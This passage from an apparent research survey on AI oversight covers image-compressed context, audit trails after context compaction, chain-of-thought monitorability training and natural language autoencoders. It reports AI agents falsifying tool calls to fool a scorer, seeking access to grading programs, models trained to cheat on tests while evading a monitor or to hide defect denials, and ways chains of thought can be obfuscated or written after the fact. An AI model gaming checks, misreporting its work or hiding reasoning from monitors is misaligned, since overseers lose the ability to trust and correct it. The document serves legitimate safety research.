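Replaying the decision with the contract as text could also mislead the investigator. *Reading is not Reasoning* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents at 10,000 points from real search tasks, giving one the history as text and the other the same history as an image. The agents chose different types of action 29% of the time. Just after receiving search results, the agent given images answered in 55% of cases, while the agent given text answered in 30% and otherwise kept searching. When both decided to search, their queries were rarely similar.

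Poor reading explains only part of this. In a separate test of simple questions about the history, the image agent scored 78% when it received the history as images and 90% when it received the same history as text. Reinforcement learning had raised its success on search tasks from 14% to 40% without improving its score on those simple questions. The two agents had also trained separately, and any two separately trained agents would probably disagree some of the time, so the 29% shouldn't be attributed to images alone.

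A better check on the payment would be to change the image. The investigator might run the agent 20 times with the saved image and find that it pays the invoice 14 times. The investigator could then repeat the runs with the limit in the image changed to £11,700, whose digits are hard to mistake for £88,500. If the agent never pays, it probably respects limits it can read. If it still pays, a misread digit is unlikely to be the explanation.

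Fan and colleagues' comparison measures what agents do, but not whether a monitor can catch them. To test monitoring directly, researchers could give one agent the same history as text and as images, tempt it to cheat, and compare how often monitors detected the cheating in each case. They would also have to separate deliberate cheating from misreading, since both could lead to the same actions.

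### Longer and shorter reasoning

Giving a model images instead of text also changes how much it writes, but the evidence conflicts on whether it writes more or less. Ge gave five models the same documents in both forms. The four general-purpose models wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as much from images, and Glyph, which had been trained on rendered text, wrote 1.13 times as much on the one benchmark where the comparison was fair. Ge also cites a report by the practitioner Can Bölük that three of four commercial models wrote two to seven times as many reasoning tokens from images. By contrast, *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reported that two open models' outputs were 5 to 19 times shorter from images, measured in characters.

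Ge suggests that the difference may depend on whether a model reasons explicitly before answering. A model that does may think for longer when the reading task is harder, while one that doesn't may answer too soon and make more mistakes. This is plausible, but the studies also used different models, tasks and ways of rendering text.

Ge's experiments give good reason to think that the image format causes the longer reasoning. When Kimi-K3 transcribed images of 115 articles and then answered questions from its transcripts, its reasoning was 0.97 times as long as when it worked from the original text. When it answered directly from the images, its reasoning was 2.09 times as long. DeepSeek's model also wrote more when working from images, even when the type was so large that the images saved almost no tokens.

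### When images save money

Developers will mostly adopt optical compression if it lowers their costs, and longer reasoning can wipe out the saving. Let *P*ₜ and *P*ᵥ be the number of input tokens when the document is text and when it is images. Let *D*ₜ and *D*ᵥ be the number of tokens the model then writes, and let *w* be the price of a written token divided by the price of an input token. The costs, in units of one input token, are:

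text: *P*ₜ + *w* × *D*ₜ

images: *P*ᵥ + *w* × *D*ᵥ

Images are cheaper when the second cost is lower than the first, which rearranges to:

*P*ₜ − *P*ᵥ > *w* × (*D*ᵥ − *D*ₜ)

Storing text as images saves money only if the input tokens saved exceed the extra output tokens multiplied by the ratio of output price to input price. Ge uses a common ratio of 5. The first two rows of the table apply this test to Ge's averages for questions about articles of roughly 5,900 tokens. The third row is a hypothetical case with Kimi-K3's compression but reasoning one-fifth as long.

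| Case | Input tokens saved | Tokens written (text → images) | Extra writing × 5 | Cheaper format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2,585 | 302 → 625 | 1,615 | Images, by 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,562 | 702 → 1,502 | 4,000 | Text; images cost 26% more |
| Reasoning five times shorter | 2,585 | 302 → 60 | −1,210 | Images, by 51% |

Kimi-K3's developer has a reason to use images of text, and doing so would give a monitor about twice as much reasoning to read. Longer chains of reasoning are generally easier to monitor, but some of the extra reasoning is probably indecision. On questions the models answered correctly whether given text or images, most of it came before they settled on their final answer. The extra reasoning could still help where the model quotes what it thinks is on the page, because the monitor can compare the quotation with the source.

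Images cost more than text with Qwen, so a developer would normally keep the text, and the monitor would then read the same words as the model. The developer might still choose images if the document wouldn't otherwise fit in the model's context. Ge's formula leaves out discounts for input that a provider has already processed, which could matter a great deal for an agent that rereads its history at every step. All of Ge's tests used questions or summaries, so the trade-off between images and text could be quite different for agents.

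The worst case for oversight also costs the developer the least. If reasoning shrinks to a fifth of its length, the developer saves money on both input and output, but the monitor has 60 tokens to read instead of 302. At the extreme, with reasoning 19 times shorter, the monitor would have about 16 tokens.

Developers may also shorten long reasoning themselves. When Ge asked Kimi-K3 to keep its thinking within 300 tokens, using images cost 32.6% less than unrestricted reasoning from text. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points, barely more than with images alone. The reasoning was still 1.58 times as long as it was from text under the same limit, but the request left a monitor less to read.

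Ge's other remedy is to start with images and switch to text if the model writes too much. The threshold is the number of written tokens that would use up the saving on input, (*P*ₜ − *P*ᵥ) / *w*, or 2,585 / 5 = 517 for Kimi-K3. Combined with a rule that sends poorly compressed documents straight to text, this saved 6% to 14% for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek's model but lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Each switch leaves an unfinished chain of thought, which a developer interested only in the answer could discard, even though it may be the only place where the model wrote down what it had misread.

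## Audit trails after context is compressed

An audit trail is a lasting record from which someone can later work out what a system did and why. A developer that discards an unfinished chain of thought discards part of that record. Suppose a company tells its agent, "Do not email outside the company," and three days later the agent sends a draft contract to an outside lawyer. An investigator would want to know whether the agent received the rule, whether the rule was still in its context when it sent the email, and what it considered before sending it. The investigator can rely on the answers only if the record is complete and unaltered.

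A log of the agent's actions can't settle most of this. The entry for the email would be the same whether the agent had lost the rule, misread it or decided to ignore it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether the agent took active steps to deceive people.

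### Monitoring now and investigating later

An investigator may be unable to find evidence that a monitor saw earlier. If an agent writes in its chain of thought that a rule forbids an email but a lawyer is waiting for it, a monitor reading the chain can block the email. If the company then deletes the chain to protect privacy or save space, an investigator will find the blocked email but no sign that the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

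An investigator can also catch violations that a monitor misses. If the agent's software has dropped a rule from its context, a monitor that sees only the current context has no basis for flagging an email to a lawyer that breaks the rule. An investigator with the original instructions can notice the conflict and work out when the rule disappeared. Investigators also have time to compare many runs and test the model again, while a monitor may have to decide within seconds.

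### What METR learned from agents' reasoning

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can later learn from written reasoning. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, often many millions of tokens long.

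The chains of thought gave the investigators evidence of motive. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program that would score their work, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

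About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or output didn't match what had really happened. Where agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their transcripts, their aim was to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read them, though OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Without those explanations, the falsified calls could have looked like an attempt to hide something from people.

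Many agents also wrote that their actions were outside their task, and some asked themselves whether those actions were ethical. These doubts rarely changed their behaviour. One agent decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, while another refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. An agent that considered this and dropped the idea would look the same in a log of actions as one that never thought of it.

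The reasoning also helped with the falsified tool calls. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then celebrated in its reasoning that the trick had worked. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. Investigators may not be able to count on this with later models, because GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought much better.

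The investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete record. Their early set of about 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the gap by trying to trace messages between agents back to their source transcripts. With the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one.

Most transcripts still had small gaps, partly because the isolated computers the agents worked on sometimes reset. A reset wiped recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. One agent later found messages it had sent and wrote that it didn't remember sending them.

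The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

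People outside OpenAI have even less evidence. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

### When a summary drops the rule

The agents in that investigation left very long transcripts, but many systems shorten their history as they work. Shortening can remove a rule entirely, whether the result is a plain English summary or a vector.

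Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this leads an agent to break the rule. Each test gave an agent a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that the rule forbade. Chen compared the agent's response to the same request with and without compaction:

decay = violation rate after compaction − violation rate with the full history

None of the seven models broke a rule when they had the full history, so the last column of the table is also the decay in percentage points. The middle column shows how often each model did the forbidden thing without having been given the rule.

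| Model | No rule given | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

Two models did worse after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the reason not to do it. However, each figure for a single model comes from only 27 runs, so Kimi's difference is three runs.

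A rule against emailing outside the company was among the most fragile, decaying by 62 points. Rules specific to one organisation decayed by an average of 50 points. General safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, decayed by an average of only 6, because models tend to follow them without a reminder. A safety test that covers only such norms would miss most of the decay.

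Several checks suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. Three AI judges examined 81 compacted histories and decided by majority whether the rule had survived. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 cases where it had survived, and broke it 40% of the time in the other 63. One judge called every rule lost, so the result depends on the other two. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, and it never broke the rule. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the violations stopped.

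Whether an agent follows rules after its context is compressed depends more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the organisation-specific rules when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's. An investigator therefore needs to know which model wrote the summary and what instructions it was given.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably made the results worse than they would be in many products. When the limit was 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke 7% of them. At 15 words, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. But long-running agents compact their history repeatedly, and after four rounds the violation rate reached 78%. The problem also appeared with LangMem, an existing package for managing agents' memory. With its summarising component, DeepSeek's model broke the rule in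 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

### Keeping rules and their sources

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning, in which the software stores the exact wording of the rule outside the summary and puts it back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the permitted tasks in a separate test, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to act.

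Pinning requires a rule that the software can find and quote, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody stated. Pinning also doesn't determine who may change the rule. In some runs, a later message that falsely claimed the operator's authority still overrode a pinned rule. Chen concludes that genuine changes to a rule need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads.

In Chen's tests, rules in the system message, where an operator puts standing instructions, didn't decay, because the software preserved that message. The same rules decayed by 50 points when given as user instructions, 45 as memory entries and 33 as tool results. Agents receive many rules in these other ways, for example from a policy document opened during a task.

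*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects evidence of similar losses. It cites *Lost in Context Compaction*, which reports that compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints and usually did worse than no compaction. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most of them.

Software can also replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia cite another study in which agents that used placeholders solved as many real programming problems as agents that used summaries, at lower cost. They take this as a sign that rules disappear because the context is rewritten, and that shortening alone does less harm.

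Chen's results suggest that compaction can lead to violations even when it rewrites nothing. The worst of four methods deleted the oldest messages, including the one that contained the rule, and agents then broke the rule in 38% of runs. A method that kept that message led to no violations. Replacing tool results with placeholders probably works well because most rules aren't in tool results. If one is, the software needs a way to restore the original result.

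Memories that an agent keeps between sessions can lose the limits on their use. A client with no right to give permission might tell the agent that it's fine to email the contract outside the company. If the agent stores only "Emailing the contract outside the company is fine", the memory omits the client's lack of authority. Shah and Kathrotia report that this kind of loss, called authority collapse, occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. But a model has to assign the labels, and a wrong label could affect every later session.

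Memories can also go out of date. When facts reversed, systems that only added new entries did worse than a system with no memory, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. For an audit, the software should keep revoked entries in a log, since the agent may have acted on one of them.

Even a perfect text record can differ from the context the model used. When an agent abandons a line of work, the software may delete that part of the conversation but leave its vectors in the KV cache on the server. In 25 of 63 cases that Shah and Kathrotia cite, leftover vectors changed a protected decision, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps the cache for a continuing session.

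### Checking that the record is complete

Shah and Kathrotia propose making a record whenever the agent's software moves information, such as when it reads a web page, compacts the history or writes a memory. Each record includes a short code, called a hash, computed from the contents of the previous record. If someone edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

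The researchers tested this in 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault such as a dropped rule. The full records were enough to identify the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. When the full records lacked the fields linking each output to the inputs behind it, the figure was 48.3%. The researchers chose both the faults and the records, so real incidents would presumably be harder to trace. On an existing collection of failure logs from systems with several agents, the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases.

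A thousand of these records take up about half a megabyte, not counting the texts they refer to. Screenshots for the same number of steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or more. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason not to record an agent that works in text.

The hashes can reveal changes to a record, but not activity that the software never recorded. The design also doesn't cover the case of an operator who controls the whole store and could rewrite the records and recalculate every hash.

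### Records that customers can't read

The encrypted reasoning that customers send back to providers is also part of the audit trail. Providers rely on customers to return it because the provider may not store a conversation between requests. According to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, the provider rejects a block of this reasoning if anyone has altered it. The post also describes weaknesses in the protection, so an encrypted block isn't perfect evidence of where it came from.

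OpenAI's encrypted compaction items extend this to the agent's older history, including some of its reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide, these items are "not intended to be human-interpretable". In one mode, developers may drop everything before the latest item to make requests smaller and faster. A developer who does this without keeping another copy loses the readable history. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar item, which customers may store but must not parse or modify.

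Published descriptions are unclear about whether these items contain text or vectors. Open Responses (2026), a public specification for this type of interface, calls the contents a "compaction summary", which suggests text. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes earlier documentation that refers to the model's "latent understanding". That phrase could refer to vectors or just be loose wording.

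That version of the service left only users' messages readable, so a rule against outside email would stay readable if a user had typed it, but not if the agent had found it in a policy file. OpenAI's automatic compaction keeps the definitions of tools added during a conversation through repeated rounds, so at least some content can be preserved exactly, and rules could be preserved the same way.

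The provider may be able to decrypt an item, but it may not have a copy if it has agreed to retain no customer data. The customer has a copy but no key to decrypt it. An investigator would need both to cooperate, and the provider would need to have kept the right key.

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a different design, in which Claude writes a summary into the conversation and the service drops everything before it. AWS's *Compaction*, the guide to this feature on Amazon's cloud, says customers can replace the instructions for the summary and pause once Claude has written it. A company could use the pause to check whether the summary still includes the email rule.

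A customer's saved transcript can be misleading about what was in the model's context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that removes old tool results or reasoning before the prompt reaches Claude, so the customer's copy may contain a policy document that the model no longer had. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* shows that whether earlier reasoning survives also depends on the compaction method. An audit trail therefore needs to include the context-editing and compaction settings.

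The Agent Client Protocol connects agents to the programs people use them through. Its proposal *Session compaction* would let users see an unencrypted summary of what compaction kept. The summary should be faithful, but including it is optional, and if the agent works from an encrypted item, users can't check the summary against it.

### One instruction in four records

The investigator's chances of explaining the email to the lawyer depend on how the company stored the rule. In each case below, the company saved the chain of thought from the time of the email but kept the older context in only one form.

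| Older context | What was the agent told? | What did it have when it acted? | What did it consider? | Is the record complete and unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | The text shows this | Clear if a log shows what the software sent | The chain shows part of it | Hashes reveal edits; gaps need a separate check |
| Summary | Only what survived is visible | The summary shows this | The chain shows part of it; earlier reasoning may be gone | Hashes reveal edits, but the summary leaves things out |
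| Vector memory | Unclear without the original | Tests of the model can give evidence | The chain shows part of it; reasoning in the vectors is unreadable | Hashes reveal edits, but not what is missing |
| Image | The image shows this if it is legible | Clear only if the agent could read the image | The chain shows part of it | Hashes reveal edits, but not what the agent misread |

With the full text, the investigator finds the rule and can confirm that the software sent it with the final request. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the lawyer works for the company and so doesn't count as an outsider, it probably misunderstood the rule. If the agent didn't mention the rule there, the investigator still can't tell whether it overlooked the rule or ignored it.

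The summary might say only, "Draft contract finished. The lawyer needs it by Friday." The rule's absence is good evidence that the agent no longer had it, so the agent probably didn't disobey deliberately. But if the company kept only the summary, it couldn't prove that it ever gave the agent the rule.

Vector memory stores the older context as numbers, so the investigator can't look up the rule. Asking the agent whether it has a rule about outside email isn't a very good test, because the question suggests the answer. A better test would be to repeat the original request with the saved vectors and the same version of the model. If the agent sends the email in 12 of 20 runs, but in none when the investigator adds the rule to the request as text, the vectors had probably lost the rule or kept it too weakly to affect the decision.

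An investigator can read the rule in the image, but the agent may have misread it at the image size it received. Missing a blurred "not" would reverse the instruction. According to Shah and Kathrotia, nobody has measured how often agents lose users' constraints when software compresses their screenshots.

The company could avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the original text together with the exact summary, vectors or image that the agent used.

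## Training and tools that keep reasoning readable

A complete archive can't show why an agent emailed a lawyer if the agent never wrote down its reasons. Some researchers therefore train models to write chains of thought that reveal more about what they will do. Others translate hidden states into text, or build systems that must periodically return to writing.

### Rewarding informative chains

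A chain of thought is useful to a monitor if it helps predict what the model will do next. Bakker and Anwar used this idea to design a training reward based on conditional mutual information, *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*), which measures how much the chain *Z* reduces uncertainty about the output *O* for someone who already knows the prompt *X*.

To estimate it, they have the model answer each prompt *n* times, then calculate how likely each output would have been after each of the *n* chains. The reward for run *i* is

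*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output and the sum runs over all *n* chains. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain than after the average chain for that prompt.

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that squares a number, and the visible tests use 2 and 3. In one run, the chain of thought reads "return 4 for 2 and 9 for 3", and the model writes a program that does only that. In another, the chain reads "multiply the input by itself". If the cheating program has a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, its average probability is 0.5, and the reward for the first chain is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits before dividing by length. If both chains had read "write a function that passes the tests", the cheating program might have had a probability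 of 0.5 after either, and the reward would be log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0.

The training concentrates on the less informative chains, because the reward stops rising once a chain is in the top quarter for its prompt. A second term penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given chain differ too much from what the starting model would produce after the same chain. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward with a private code, for example by writing "tidy function" whenever it was about to cheat.

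### Repairing three damaged models

Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. The first was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose chains of thought they had shortened with a length penalty. A judge model scored the chains from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, and the table gives the combined score on GPQA Diamond.

| Version | Median tokens | Monitorability score | Accuracy |
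|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% |
| 100 steps of compression | 367 | 3.62 | 46.5% |
| 200 steps of compression | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% |
| 200 steps, then mutual-information training | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% |

The new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings, but the chains also grew by almost half. The model stopped after 100 steps of compression had chains of similar length and nearly the same score, and it did slightly better on AIME problems (3.73 against 3.69). A developer who controls the length penalty could apparently get most of this benefit by compressing less. The retrained model's clearest advantage was on the worst of four chains for each GPQA question, where it averaged 3.44, against 3.34 for the model stopped early.

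The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to pass visible programming tests while fooling a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of runs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6% of runs, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those runs while wrongly flagging 3.9% of the others. The share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. When the training omitted the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other runs.

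The third model was another version of GPT-OSS-120B, playing a customer-support agent. Training on invented documents had taught it to deny known product defects and to keep the denial out of its reasoning. The new training cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%. However, the denial rate varied a lot between runs, and 200 steps before the end of training it had averaged only 14.1%.

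The method also helped with undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, monitors that read part of a chain of thought became better at predicting whether the response would be unsafe.

### Training without a monitor

If developers reward a model whenever a monitor approves of its chain of thought, the model can earn the reward by hiding its cheating from that monitor. Mutual-information training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts or labels for bad behaviour, so the model gets no direct feedback on what a monitor would catch. A model that writes out its plan to cheat in plain words and then cheats can earn as much reward as an honest one.

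In earlier work, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, added a similar reward while they were training models against a monitor. It prevented the models from learning to disguise their reasoning. They also proved that mutual information between chain and output is necessary for a chain to help a monitor but doesn't guarantee that it will. If *Y* is the property a monitor looks for, such as cheating, the total splits into two parts:

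*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

Only the first part helps detect cheating. For example, a chain of thought that listed every variable name in a program would raise the second part by making the program easier to predict, but it would not reveal that the program had hard-coded the test answers.

A model can also earn the reward with a chain of thought that states the answer without explaining it. Anwar and colleagues didn't see chains become copies of the output, but they acknowledge that the reward could encourage this. In Bakker and Anwar's published customer-support examples, the retrained model's chains typically end by stating the final answer, though the original model's chains often did much the same.

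The reward also does not depend on what words mean to people. The chains of a model that always wrote an honest-looking chain before cheating and a guilty-looking one before honest work would predict its outputs perfectly. Because the penalty measures change from the starting model, it discourages the model from inventing such a code but may do little about one that the starting model already uses. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains survive later training or new pressure to evade a monitor.

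Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that rewarding only safe-looking outputs can make the chain harder to monitor. The model may generalise from producing safe-looking outputs to producing safe-looking chains. Also, because a safe-looking chain makes a safe-looking output more likely, training reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

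The choice of training tasks may improve chains without any reward for their content. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, the researchers trained models on maths, code and science, then on following instructions. Adding the second stage raised Qwen3-4B's best g-mean² from 0.54 to 0.64 and a smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. The researchers attribute such gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt. The models didn't come to rely more on their written reasoning, so a chain may be more informative to a monitor without having more influence on the answer.

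### Translating hidden states into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and presented it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They start with two copies of the model they want to study. They insert a hidden state into the prompt of the first copy, the verbaliser, in place of a token's vector, and the verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the original vector from the description alone.

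Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state, so the researchers can't mark the verbaliser's text directly. They reward it for enabling an accurate reconstruction, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average vector)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average vector scores 0. If the guess has an error of 0.8 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.24, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

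This reward doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned to gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They later paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the verbaliser wasn't relying on a code hidden in its wording.

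The descriptions helped explain several puzzles. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of Claude's internal computation supported this.

Other uses of NLAs are more directly relevant to oversight. In 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard programming benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Anthropic also gave an automated auditor a model that had been trained to conceal a motive. With an NLA, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared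 with less than 3% with other tools.

### Why a good reconstruction can mislead

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to pick out the right vector. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the vector represents. In one of Anthropic's examples, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The reconstructor could still use the name because it points towards Korean history, but a reader would believe that the model had read about that chronicle.

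*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers started training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on false descriptions they had asked Claude to write. This NLA scored 0.68 on reconstruction, almost matching a normal NLA's 0.70, although a judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction improved. Both NLAs could score well despite their implausible claims partly because they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which is enough to recover much of the vector. An NLA trained only to describe the end of each passage scored 0.67.

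Anthropic's larger NLA was more reliable. About 64% of its claims about a passage's general theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details. Its developers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means. They can also edit a description, reconstruct a hidden state from each version and add the difference to the model's own hidden state. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude planning a rhyme, Claude changed its rhyme about half the time. Such a test can show that the model uses the information in the description. But false claims about a motive are harder to catch than false claims about a passage, because there is no text to check them against.

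### Newer translators

Several groups have tried to fix these problems since May. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge given only a description could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the passages contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the descriptions' claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate on its Claude models.

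Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector to clean up, along with the description. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. Without the noisy copy, the reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful description. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that the original vector points right. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It can still reward a false claim that helps the reconstructor recover the vector.

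*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trains a model so that its hidden states are easier to decode. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe how extra training changed a model's hidden states. They tested models that had learned to conceal a secret word and recovered the word from most of them. This could help an auditor who has both versions of a model find out what the training added.

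Activation oracles answer questions about a model's hidden state instead of describing it freely. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that existing oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. Its changes made them more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. Oracles can also be misled by the wording of a question. An oracle asked whether the model was planning to deceive someone may describe a plausible plan that isn't in the hidden state.

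All these translators generate extra text, which costs money. At 500 tokens per description, describing 1,000 continuous thoughts would take 500,000 tokens, probably far more than the written reasoning those thoughts replaced. Anthropic says NLAs are too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript. They are better suited to investigating a few suspicious moments than to continuous monitoring, and a monitor would need a cheaper tool, such as a probe, to find those moments.

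### Designs that return to text

An overseer would have less to translate if a model that reasons in vectors regularly had to write some of its reasoning in words. Abstract chain of thought already does this to some extent on hard problems. It lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by only about one percentage point, but most of the reasoning was still in ordinary words.

When a model writes out its reasoning and an encoder compresses the text afterwards, as with Li and colleagues' encoder, every step stays readable. Compression saves memory with almost no loss of accuracy, but the model still writes as many tokens as it would without it.

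In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose teaching a model to end its forward passes early on easily predicted tokens. The model would then have fewer layers in which to reason silently and would have to write more of its reasoning down. They expect this to improve monitorability, though the chains of thought would presumably be longer.

A model could also be required to write checkpoints, which are short statements produced at intervals or before it acts. Suppose the 60-layer model from earlier has 1,000 continuous thoughts and writes a 60-token checkpoint after every 50 thoughts. It would write 20 checkpoints totaling 1,200 tokens, so the checkpoints would take more passes than the thoughts.

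The checkpoints wouldn't necessarily interrupt the hidden computation, either. Later thoughts can still use the cached vectors of earlier ones, so results can pass between them without appearing in the text. The longest opaque chain would stay at roughly 5,160,000 steps. If the software deleted the vectors at each checkpoint and the model continued from its text alone, the chain would shorten to about 258,000 steps, but the model would lose anything it hadn't written down, much as agents lose rules that a summary leaves out.

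### Checkpoints written after the decision

A model can reach a decision in its vectors and write a justification afterwards. For example, before sending an email, an agent might write, "The lawyer works for the company, so the rule on outside email doesn't apply." That might be its reason for sending the email. Or it might have decided much earlier because the deadline was close, and then written something a monitor would accept.

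This can happen even to a model that reasons in words. In one published case that Bakker and Anwar collect, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving a maths problem and derived the fraction 27903/32768, then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The true sum is 60,671, but 237 was the benchmark's correct answer. The written calculation looked like a derivation but did not produce that answer, which Anthropic thinks the model had probably memorised.

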